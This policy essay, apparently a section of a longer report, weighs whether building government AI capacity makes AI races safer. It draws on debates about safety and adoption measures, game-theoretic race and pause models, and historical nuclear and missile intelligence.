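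Pauses and an independent board would be harder to keep in a race, because they work by slowing the project down. The board also needs Congress to act first. The memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command shows senior officials preparing to rely on existing powers if Congress does not legislate. An AI project that began under existing powers could be training models before anyone had the legal authority to refuse permission.

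Sharing the project with allies could make it more threatening to China, even if it also made the project less open to misuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, and argues that it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or company. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow gradually and absorb the remaining frontier projects before seeking agreements with adversaries. Until then, China would face a larger coalition with more computing power, and could reasonably find it more alarming than an American project alone.

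## Two views in between: the kind of capacity decides, or competence is not what is missing

A government becomes more competent at AI whether it hires engineers to inspect data centres or to build superintelligence. Someone who accepts most of the sceptic's case could still want to pay for the inspectors. Vaintrob takes a similar position, although she wants faster adoption overall. She calls the choice between speeding up and slowing down "oversimplified and impractical", because nobody controls the pace of adoption across the whole federal government. A general push for speed could remove important safety measures for very little gain, while general restrictions could block uses that are valuable and fairly safe. She would rather judge each measure by its own benefits and drawbacks.

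### Sorting the measures

Vaintrob sorts measures by whether they help adoption, safety or both.

| Main effect | Examples |
|---|---|
| Helps both | Hire technical experts at competitive pay; let one agency reuse another's approval of an AI product; modernise data systems |
| Reduces risk | Test advanced models before using them in high-stakes work; keep backup systems and staff who can take over if an AI system fails; keep decisions about buying AI separate from decisions about regulating its makers |
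| Speeds adoption | Help important agencies work out which tasks AI could do; build tools for government buyers; get advanced products through security approval |

She also prefers safeguards that are easy to apply, keep working as AI improves and survive a crisis. Overstretched agencies drop burdensome rules, often when the rules matter most, and a clumsy safeguard can make a system look safe when it isn't. She is just as wary of loud campaigns for government AI, which may lead agencies to buy weak tools or ignore security.

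Vaintrob classifies measures by their purpose, but a budget pays for people and machines that can serve several purposes. Talent appears in all three of her groups, as a goal in itself among the measures that help both sides, as an ingredient of testing among the safeguards, and as something agencies need before they can adopt AI. The same engineer could belong in any of the groups, depending on what the agency asks her to do.

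Vaintrob counts technical expertise as good for both safety and adoption because experts let an agency build its own tools, avoid overpaying suppliers and test products independently. The agency gets these benefits while the experts work on those tasks, but they can be moved. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to transfer three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. That same month, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy.

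None of this shows that the three officials will work on weapons or surveillance. They may have more influence on safety from the White House, and ABC News reports that some people argue being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. But anyone who had paid to put experts in an independent testing centre would now be paying for advisers to the president, even though nobody had broken a rule.

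A transfer to the armed forces could also do some good. In LawAI's scenario of a military warning system that relies on unreliable data, an engineer who had spent years testing AI models would be more likely than most officers to distrust the alerts. Whether she could prevent a disaster would depend on her authority to take the system out of service.

Hiring experts for a named testing team, with a mandate that is hard to change, therefore seems to help both safety and adoption. A general hiring drive is closer to an adoption measure, because the new staff will go wherever the government has the most AI work. Modernising data systems may be even harder to classify, because clean, connected records help an agency use AI more safely, but a surveillance programme needs the same records. Vaintrob wants controls on which data an AI system can reach, but the leaders most likely to misuse the data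 may be able to change those controls.

She would also build some capacity outside the American government, in case it never becomes capable. Her suggestions include independent auditors who could act on the government's behalf, and AI institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands. This would also make diversion harder, since a president cannot reassign a private auditor's staff. But a private auditor cannot force a company to submit to an audit unless a government gives it that power.

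### Protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the selective view a more general form in *Existential Risks* (2002). His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial value, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, research on vaccines and sensors could get ahead of research that makes germs more dangerous.

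Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the principle for governments, companies and philanthropists who fund research. They describe three kinds of protective technology, which one of them explains further in a later chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*):

- Safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons.
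- Defensive technology limits the harm and leaves the dangerous technology as it was. A vaccine does this for a germ.
- Substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

A government's AI systems could have all three. An agency could log every search its officials make, repair the software that a hacking agent would attack, and use a narrow program where a general-purpose agent would be riskier.

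The history of the nuclear locks suggests that the timing of a safeguard matters inside organisations as well. Sandberg notes that the American armed forces resented the locks and took years to install them properly. They may even have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros, he adds. He concludes that security added late is often ineffective, even more so in organisations than in machines. An AI programme that starts without outside oversight may be just as hard to correct.

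To use the principle, a funder has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. But even people whose job is to look for military uses can miss important ones. Soviet censors let the scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

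Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose many effects are hard to predict, and to fail when one side can gain only at another's expense. Both limits apply to AI capacity in a race between states. He considers research on making AI safe a much clearer case, because powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before anyone knew how to control it.

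Sandberg also sees an advantage in having many funders, because a worthwhile protective project can go ahead if just one of them recognises its value. But one funder is also enough to start a harmful project by mistake. If ten funders independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Funders of government AI could lower that chance by sharing their reasons for turning projects down.

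The main weakness of differential development is dual use. Bostrom called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral", but thought they were an advantage in the hands of responsible countries. Few governments consider themselves irresponsible, so almost any of them could claim this exception for a military AI programme. Bostrom also recommended promoting surveillance because it would help enforce rules against dangerous technology. In a footnote, he conceded that dictators could use it too, and suggested that citizens should be able to monitor the surveillance agencies.

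*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) tries to get around the dual-use problem in cybersecurity by selecting the users instead of the tools. Software that automatically attacks a network to find its weak points is as useful to a criminal as to the network's owner. The report therefore recommends "differential access", in which developers would release less risky AI tools widely, give more dangerous ones to vetted defenders, and restrict the most dangerous to a select few. Withholding the tools from everyone would not be safe either, since attackers could use openly available models, steal better ones or build their own.

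Choosing who may use an AI protects better against misuse by criminals than by the government itself. In one of the report's schemes for the most dangerous systems, an operator such as a government keeps sole access to the AI and runs simulated attacks on other organisations' networks. A hospital or power company would learn its weaknesses without having access to the AI. But the government would have an AI as capable of attacks as a hostile state, and mainly its own rules would keep it from using that AI on real targets.

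Rules are harder to repurpose than tools. In their preprint on the concept of differential technology development, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues saw merit in extending the principle beyond technologies to methods and the design of institutions. A weapons programme gains little from a law that makes a testing centre publish its findings, or from a procedure for halting a dangerous project. Leaders cannot use such rules against another country, though they can repeal or ignore them.

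### Competence without the will to use it

Michael Dickens, who wrote a long reply to Vaintrob, doubts that the problem is a lack of government competence. He thinks officials could already write good AI regulations but are unwilling to. He cites, for example, SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of frontier models, which he considered well enough written but which the governor vetoed in 2024. AI companies will dislike strict rules however skilfully officials draft them, so Dickens would concentrate on persuading regulators to do what most of the public already wants.

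He also thinks adoption could make officials less willing to act. Once an agency relies on AI for its daily work, restrictions on AI would make that work harder, so its staff have a reason to oppose them. He argues that if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, a government that used it everywhere would be less likely to ban it. Government contracts would also give AI companies more money to develop stronger models. He doubts the value of hiring experts too, because he believes machine learning engineers are on average less keen on regulation than other people.

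Vaintrob answered that a government needs both competence and willingness. She thought it was not on course to become competent, and that nobody can be sure how willing it will become. She expected companies to have more influence over a government that has no experts of its own or buys from a single supplier. Such a government would have to trust outsiders to test models and to say which policies would work. She thought government purchases would matter little compared with private demand. She shared some of Dickens's worry that a more effective government might act against its own people, but thought having almost no governance of AI would be worse.

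Another reader suggested that competence might create willingness. Many people oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to botch it, and a more capable government might win their trust. That could well be true over decades, but the reader conceded that relying on it would be a doubtful strategy if powerful AI is coming soon.

A calculation shows why it matters whether willingness or competence is scarcer. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of being willing to act on a serious danger, and a 50% chance of acting well if it is willing. The chance of effective action is then 5%.

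| Change | Willing to act | Acts well if willing | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| More competence | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| More willingness | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| More competence, but dependence reduces willingness | 7% | 70% | 4.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how Dickens could be right even if adoption makes officials much better at their jobs. In the last row, a fall of three percentage points in willingness cancels the whole gain in competence.

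His argument about dependence applies far more to adoption than to testing. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities does not need them to run its own office, and its findings may give leaders a reason to act. Even for adoption, the problem is probably still small in the United States, where most known federal uses are at the pilot stage or earlier and agencies could give them up without much trouble. But it will grow if agencies dismiss the people who used to do the work.

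Willingness can also change much faster than competence. An accident or an election can change a government's priorities within weeks, whereas even the faster ways to hire outside AI experts take months. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. More testers would not have made that pact compulsory, but if Congress passed a binding version next year, the government would need people who could check the companies' claims, and it would be too late to start training them. Dickens is probably right about what is holding back American regulation now, but that is a poor reason to delay building a testing team.

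### What would settle the disagreement

Advocates, sceptics and the people in between disagree mostly about five questions of fact:

- Does better information calm races? A government that can measure its rival's progress may find it slower than it feared, and relax. It may also discover that it is slightly behind and cut safety work to catch up. If governments usually hurry, even a small team of analysts could be dangerous.
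- Does capacity stay with its purpose? Vaintrob's sorting works only if testers and computers mostly remain where their funders put them. If diverted capacity did three times as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, a one-in-four chance of diversion would cancel the expected benefit.
- Does capacity strengthen rulers against citizens? This danger would exist even if a country had no foreign rivals. It probably depends on how independent the courts and legislature are, and a single election can change that.
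- Does expertise resist capture? Skilled officials are harder to mislead, but they may also hope for a job at the company they oversee or need its permission to see new models. Political leaders may want their reputation for honesty more than their honest advice.
- How much danger does ignorance itself cause? A government that knows little about AI still buys it, commands armed forces and has to guess what its rivals are doing. If its mistakes would usually be minor, it can afford to wait until the other questions are clearer. If they could start a war or let an uncontrollable model loose, some risk of diversion may be worth accepting.

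## What models of technology races say about better-informed governments

Nobody has enough experience of AI races to know whether better information makes them safer. Game theorists have studied the question with simplified models, which cannot predict what a particular leader will do but help show what the answer depends on.

### The basic race

Much of this work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

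1. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

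The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

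Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*).

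If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the fewest safety precautions. The most capable team still wins, so the risk is high mainly when all the teams are weak.

If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses its safety level based on ∆, its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than ∆. The leader sets its own safety at ∆/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, because this is the highest level at which the second team would gain nothing by overtaking. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

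The overall risk is the average over all possible randomly assigned capabilities. In the table, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

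For two bitter rivals with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, µ equals *en*, so teams that know nothing take no risks. If they know their own capabilities, *k* is 2 and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 1/3. If they know everyone's capabilities, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The same formulas give the other rows below.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1, µ = 2) | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
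| Three bitter rivals (n = 3, e = 1, µ = 2) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 17/32 |
| Two milder rivals, skill matters less (n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is dangerous, since ignorance is always the safest condition in their model. But in the first row, teams learning about their own capability adds 33 percentage points to the risk, while learning about the rival's adds only another eight. In the last row, learning about the rival lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. When teams differ so little in skill, a team that knows only its own capability nearly always takes risks, whereas a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead may not need to.

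No government can choose complete ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues considered AI developers close to not knowing their own capability, because developers knew their resources but had little idea how hard the task was or which method would work. Companies that build and test frontier models today know much more. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and neither is always safer in their model.

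### A state as an extra racer

A government that starts its own AI project adds a team to the race. For the bitter rivals, a third team raises the risk from 1/3 to 1/2 if capabilities are private and from 5/12 to 17/32 if they are public. But an extra team lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1% if capabilities are private, but raises it from 12% to 17% if they are public.

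All of this assumes that the state races like everyone else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It also finds that a more crowded race is more dangerous, but that "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. A developer that convincingly commits to going slowly gives the others less reason to hurry. A government project built for safety rather than speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to an article on the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work.

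A new Manhattan Project would not have that effect, since its purpose would be to race. A safety-first project would have it only if the project kept putting safety first when a competitor pulled ahead, and if its rivals believed it would.

In the same model, giving developers more resources, as governments do when they provide computing power, always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also raises the chance of disaster or lowers it depends on how many developers are competing. If there are only a few, they may put some of the extra resources into safety. But subsidizing every developer in a crowded market could make the race more dangerous, even if each one also hired more safety researchers.

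### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth a great deal. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, take two states and replace the certain winner with a probability. If *k* is now a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

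exp(*mk*ᵢ) / (exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)).

Here *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Publishing both states' capabilities reduces competition if it shows that they are far apart, because the weaker state cannot gain much by cutting safety and the stronger one does not need to. But if it shows that they are close together, they may cut safety drastically to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

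Luck affects rivals' choices more when they know they are close in capability. If a small gain in speed no longer decides the race, both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability cannot tell whether the race is close, so a change in *m* affects its choice less.

Disclosure may not raise the risk much, even in a very decisive race. For the values in that simulation, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public.

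Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before the winner finishes. Each side then bears the burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. These races seem closer to AI, where the second-best model could also do great harm.

The modelers expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and high when the race is nearly over, so openness would be most useful early on. This is inconvenient for a government because, when the race becomes tighter, it can't forget what it has already learned. It could publish less later, but a rival used to regular disclosures might take the change as a sign of a breakthrough.

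### Strengthening a laggard

Government capacity can also change which state leads the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy it early and accept a higher chance of a disaster that harms both.

The laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. Helping it catch up then makes the race more dangerous, because it becomes able to compete. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it is willing to gamble on a technology it barely understands. Helping it catch up then lowers the risk, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

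A state far behind in AI may therefore be harmless until public investment brings it close to the leader. It could then act recklessly until it became capable enough to be careful again. Stopping the programme halfway would be worse than either never starting it or completing it. Close rivals are the dangerous ones in the 2013 model with public knowledge, but in this model they can wait and learn.

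Stafford and colleagues also warn of risk compensation, which happens when people respond to a safer technology by using it less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state could deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 30% chance, and that it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then cut the danger of the powerful version to 15%. If that is low enough for the state to switch, their work has tripled the risk. Had they cut it to 3%, switching would have reduced the risk. A small improvement in safety can therefore be worse than a large one or none at all. This problem arises only if the state would otherwise have chosen the cautious version. If enmity is so high that it would use the powerful version anyway, any improvement helps.

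A leader might also prevent a race by making a deal with the laggard. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The deal doesn't need perfect monitoring, and the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. But both governments would need a fairly good idea of the gap, so technical intelligence about a rival could help to prevent a race in this case.

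### Stopping and pausing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought a pause would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask when two firms would stop voluntarily.

In their model, each firm advances its technology until it stops for good. Going further earns more profit but raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. Past that point, a firm that stops can count on the other to stop too, because the danger outweighs what the other could gain by continuing alone.

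If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. In the simplest version of the model, the average delay must be shorter than (λ − α + β)/(*r*α) to rule this out. Here α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it, λ is the rate at which disaster strikes during a race, and *r* is how heavily firms discount the future. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the average delay must be under 15 periods. If λ is only 0.6, it must be under seven. Monitoring has to be faster when the technology is less dangerous, because firms have less reason to stop.

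Trust complicates this. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, and puts the chance that it is rational at only about 8%. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples:

- With an average delay of three periods, rational firms may stop together at once, though they may also race to disaster.
- With a delay of one period, they always race. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped is now cheap, so neither stops without it.
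- With a delay of half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

Slightly better monitoring can therefore make outcomes worse, even when much better monitoring would improve them. If trust is low enough, no amount of monitoring prevents the race.

The same two economists published a second model in September 2026, after Amodei had called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development, and disaster can strike only when the leading model is ahead of it. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing:

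| Hazard of racing | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both regardless of what happens |

With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms race if *g* is 0.5, because the limits are then 0.5 and 1. If *g* is 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace instead. Public money that speeds up safety research could therefore lead firms to slow down, because they would give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. But research that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety lowers the hazard and favours racing, which is another case of risk compensation.

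Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and a firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. If *g* is 0.5 and the firm can hide its work for six months, its lead is equivalent to three months at full speed. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing may last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. Government inspectors could do the same.

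### When a state might want a moratorium

In the 2013 model, the enmity scale limits how much worse a disaster can be than a rival's victory, and at *e* = 1 the two are equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a disaster be as bad as the players think it is. Two states each choose to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe causes a loss of *C*.

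The chance of winning follows the same kind of function as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with technological uncertainty, σ, acting as the inverse of decisiveness. For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following minimum values of *C* at which pausing is in a state's self-interest.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
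| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, leaders who think losing control would be five times as bad as victory would be good would pause if they trusted the rival to pause too, and race otherwise. Leaders who think it would be ten times as bad would pause regardless. Greater uncertainty lowers the thresholds for both kinds of pause, because racing is less likely to bring victory.

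A joint pause is harder to reach when the rivals are unequal. Under the conditions in the first row, a state with a 90% chance of winning at equal levels of safety would pause whatever its rival did once *C* reached about 1. The weaker state would keep racing until *C* reached 3.7, so between those values only the stronger state would pause.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing, and cite public statements, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. The institutes are weak evidence, because the American one has since lost staff. One of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and another has posts there and at a university. Their model assumes that states choose once and agree on how bad losing control would be. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race as a contest to move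 first and reaches a gloomier view. He tries to explain why America and China are speeding up their investment even though both acknowledge the possibility of catastrophe.

### What fits AI in 2026

In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own. Some of the assumptions fit the present better than others.

The models that allow pauses are more realistic than those in which each side chooses once, because developers make a series of AI systems and can change speed between them. Disclosure is most harmful when nobody can respond to it with restraint. If two teams learn that they are level in the race and then have only one decision to make, they cut corners on safety. If they can watch each other slow down, the same disclosure lets each reward the other's caution. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both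 firms know how the danger grows, and no one knows that about AI.

The decisiveness of the race is harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as each frontier model largely is. Yet competitors usually match a leading model fairly soon, so a small lead has not brought lasting victory. That could change quickly if AI began to improve itself. Publishing detailed capability comparisons might therefore be harmless now but become dangerous if a lead of a few weeks seemed enough to win.

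The models also suggest that it matters what a government's experts learn. Learning a rival's exact position can make a close race more dangerous, while learning about the danger itself is much more likely to make it safer. In the earlier example of two bitter rivals with µ = 2, the risk of disaster is 33% when each knows only its own capability. Suppose an assessment reveals both sides' capabilities but also convinces them that a disaster would be twice as great a loss as defeat, when they had thought the two equally bad. That lowers *e* from 1 to 0.5, and the risk falls to 23% despite the disclosure, but only if both sides believe the assessment.

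### Racer, referee or both

The models differ in who is racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms, as do Fudenberg and Koh, although they think their results may also apply to countries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as the two main players. Both descriptions are partly right, since American companies compete with one another while their government worries about China.

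A government could act as a referee, telling competing companies quickly and credibly whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace. Its inspectors would need access to internal models, enough skill to detect hidden progress, and permission to report a breach. They would not have to publish which company was slightly ahead. But American inspectors can't examine Chinese companies, so slowing the race between countries would require inspectors whom both governments accepted, or evidence that each government could check for itself.

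A government that builds frontier AI while inspecting other developers would be regulating its own competitors. Its inspectors would see rivals' unreleased models, and its own project could clearly use what they learned. Companies would have good reason to hide their progress, which would lengthen the delay that inspection is supposed to shorten. The inspectors would therefore need to be separate from the project's staff and legally barred from passing companies' secrets to it, ideally before the project began.

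## Technical intelligence in real arms races: the German bomb and the missile gap

Two American weapons programmes offer a test of whether better information calms an arms race. In the 1940s the United States raced Germany to the atomic bomb. In the late 1950s it raced the Soviet Union to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. Both rivals were much further behind than Washington feared. Historians know roughly what the government believed about each rival, when it learned of its mistake and what it did next.

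### Racing a programme that had stalled

Many of the scientists who began the British and American bomb programmes did so because they feared that Hitler would get the weapon first (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one.

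The American government spent only $15 million on the bomb in the first three years. In September 1942 it made the bomb a top priority, and over the next three years it spent more than 100 times as much. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme, so the Americans expanded their effort at about the time the Germans stopped competing.

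The Allies took almost two years to find this out. They repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for reactors, but they seem to have done little spying on the programme itself, which Ord finds surprising. In December 1943 the army assembled the first Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing Allied armies to look for German atomic research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, two physicists in Italy told the team that a German bomb would take at least a decade, but they had done no atomic work for Germany and were guessing. By November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, had established that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

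Watson (2018) claims in *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed* that the British government knew this for well over a year and did not tell the Americans. If he is right, the Allies had the information they needed while much of the money was still unspent, and the failure was in sharing intelligence rather than collecting it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to deter Hitler, and he left when he heard in late 1944 that there was no German bomb. In his *Rotblat Account*, written some 40 years later, he also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of being a spy. Rotblat showed that the charges were false, but he still had to promise not to discuss his reasons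 for leaving with anyone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

### Why good news did not stop the project

The project had acquired other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and many people thought the bomb would save American lives by ending that war quickly. Some officials also wanted to finish before the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan, or to negotiate with Stalin from a stronger position. The case is therefore an imperfect test, because good news about Germany was no reason to stop preparing a weapon for use against Japan.

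The money already spent also had an influence. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. A more respectable argument for finishing it was that, by the time Alsos reported, the remaining work would cost far less than what had already been spent. About two thirds of the project's cost was for construction, and it spent half its budget in 1944 alone.

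Secrecy prevented a full debate on the question. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told the atomic scientists to leave policy alone, and Rotblat did not tell his colleagues why he had left. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached the president.

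But secrecy only partly explains why the scientists kept working on the bomb. By May 1945 everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered, and the work continued. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of the minority with qualms, some wanted to see whether the physics was right, some hoped to shorten the war with Japan and others feared for their careers. Telling the scientists sooner what Alsos had found might have led a few more to resign, but probably not enough to stop the project.

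Earlier information might have done more. Einstein had signed the letter that first alerted President Roosevelt, and after the war he said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. Nobody could have told him that in 1939, because the German scientists did not know it either. Ord considers the decision to race reasonable on the evidence available then, even though signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. Good intelligence would probably have been most useful in early 1943, when Germany had already given up its best chance and the Americans had not yet spent most of the money.

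### The state with the best spies

The Soviet Union had by far the best information about its rivals' atomic programmes, and used it to speed up its own. In September 1941 one of its agents in London sent a summary of Britain's research on the bomb. By early 1942 the Soviet government knew that Britain, America and Germany were all working on one, and it expanded its own small programme. Spies later told Soviet scientists that reactors could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb. Ord reports common estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

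Some of this intelligence was stolen engineering, which would speed up any programme. But knowing that others thought a bomb feasible was valuable by itself, because it gave the Soviet government reason to believe the expense would not be wasted. Hiroshima then removed any remaining doubt, and Stalin's government expanded the programme again.

An intelligence service that has judged one rival well may still judge the next one poorly. The American services that had correctly assessed the German programme expected no Soviet bomb before 1953, according to a dissertation by the historian Houghton, and were wrong by almost four years. In Germany, the Alsos mission could seize documents and question the scientists, but nobody could do that in the Soviet Union.

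### How many missiles the Soviets had

The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. It took hold in 1957, when the Soviets tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his country was mass-producing missiles.

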